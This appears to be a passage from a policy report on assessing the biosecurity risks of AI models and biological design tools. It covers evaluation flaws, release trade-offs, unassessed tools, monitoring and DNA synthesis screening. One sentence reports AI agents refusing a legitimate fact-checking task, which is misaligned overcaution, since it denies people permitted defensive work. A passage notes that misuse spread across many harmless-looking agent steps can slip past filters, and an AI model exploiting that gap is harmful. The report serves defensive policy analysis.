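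Luhachack and colleagues suggest assessing what an agent can do as well as its knowledge. An agent with no outside tools may need only ordinary guidance on responsible use, but one that can order DNA or control laboratory instruments may need formal controls, such as a person's approval before it takes any action outside the computer. By this standard, an assessment needs repeating whenever the agent is given access to something new.

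### Errors that make a system look more dangerous than it is

Easy tests can make almost any model look alarming. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than real work. WMDP's designers wanted to help researchers make models forget dangerous information, which may explain why it doesn't measure practical laboratory knowledge well. Epoch AI also found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A model that outscores experts on such a test could simply be good at remembering facts.

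Tests of biological tools can have a similar flaw. A model may solve some sequence-based tasks by picking up simple statistical patterns, such as sequence length, without understanding the biology. Testers can check for this by removing or balancing those patterns. If a score drops from 85% to 55% when all the sequences are the same length, most of the model's apparent skill probably came from using length.

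A weak human baseline also exaggerates the danger, for example when experts get too little time or the comparison group has no internet access.

AI-generated designs may also fail when somebody makes them. The Congressional Research Service notes that they may not be viable and so may present no biosecurity risk. Assessors who count every design that a computer predicts will work are likely to overestimate the danger, especially for designs unlike those in the model's training data. *Beyond sequence similarity* reports significant gaps in what scientists know about where biological models' predictions fail.

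Most assessments also leave out the harm a tool could prevent. According to the National Academies, biological AI tools can improve disease surveillance and speed up the development of vaccines and antibodies. General-purpose models can also help prevent harm. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* found that using AI to gather information about customers ordering synthetic DNA was much faster and cheaper than relying on people alone, and about as accurate.

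Whether these benefits justify a release depends on how the system is released. In this invented example, a unit of harm prevented counts the same as a unit of harm caused.

| Form of release | Expected harm added | Expected harm prevented | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted, verified users only | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Open weights | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Hosted access is the best choice here because it keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the harm. An assessor who counted only the added harm would reject both hosted access and open weights, while one who compared open weights only with no release would publish the weights.

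Safeguards can also hinder defensive work. When Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check the review of biosecurity benchmarks, nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner had to finish the checking by hand.

### The tools nobody assesses

These errors matter only for systems that someone assesses, and just about 30 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey have a documented risk assessment. A separate survey found safeguards in only 3% of biological tools.

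Risks that an assessment misses would matter less if developers kept the riskiest tools private. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the Global Risk Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capability and how easy it was to get. Of the 57 tools the index scored, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

About 1,166 models in Epoch AI's survey have no documented assessment. If just 1% of them are dangerous, that is about 12 dangerous models. The 1% is an assumption, and checking it would require assessing at least a random sample. A sample of 100 would take far less work than assessing all of them, and it would include tools that experts hadn't already thought to worry about.

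Assessors also lack good tests for many of these models. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* says the number of biological tools has grown faster than the ability to measure their performance and reliability. It recommends standard computer tests based on data that laboratories have already validated, which would help users choose a tool and assessors judge its risks.

US research policy leaves much of this gap open. A White House policy from July 2026 restricts high-risk experiments, including those that grew out of computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building a model that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. Without such involvement, a research group could build and publish such a model outside the policy's scope.

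Some tools may never appear in a survey. The Frontier Model Forum warns that non-experts could use agents to assemble or adapt biological tools for narrow purposes. If someone did this privately, reviewers would have no publication to find and no developer to ask for an assessment.

### What has to continue after release

Monitoring can reveal misuse that testers didn't anticipate and gives some evidence of what users intend. Anthropic could investigate its five biological cases because people were using Claude on its servers. Developers can't monitor downloaded models this way. For AI agents, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for warning signs across a series of actions, including the tools an agent runs and the data it opens. A filter built for single chatbot answers could miss a plan spread over 40 harmless-looking steps.

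Incident reports let others learn from what one company sees. Someone banned by one AI company can open an account with another, which may not recognise the pattern of misuse unless the first company shares it. Anthropic says it passed information to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Reports of failed attempts would also help assessors replace some of their guesses about who tries to misuse AI and where they get stuck. State laws that require incident reports cover large AI developers, so a university group that finds misuse of its protein tool may have no obvious place to report it.

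Reassessment deals with abilities that improve after release and with new combinations of tools. Luhachack and colleagues suggest reassessing after developments such as an agent becoming able to turn a broad biological goal into laboratory work, or a model becoming good at predicting microbes' traits from their genes. Triggers like these are better than an annual review alone, because a tool's risk could change as soon as someone connects it to an automated laboratory. Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated thresholds for these triggers and that continuous evaluation would be expensive.

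Screening DNA orders helps restrict access to the materials someone would need, and it also gives some protection against open-weight models and tools that nobody assessed. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

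The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution could lose its federal funding if one of its researchers breaks the rules. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

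NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the policy but objects that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. An attacker is more likely to be among those private customers than to apply for a federal grant, though an employee of a funded laboratory could still be dangerous. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier to screen orders, and bipartisan bills in both chambers would be a starting point.

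Screening also has to work across borders, because an attacker could order from a supplier in another country. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the US. The effect would be stronger if the rules applied to all American customers.

Better design tools will make screening harder, because a new sequence can have a dangerous function without closely resembling a known threat. Researchers have already found weaknesses of this kind and worked with screening providers to improve detection. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes giving defenders early access to new biological models for the same purpose. If StrainCast's developers found that existing screening software might miss some of a new version's designs, they could delay the release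 for a few weeks while the software's makers updated it.
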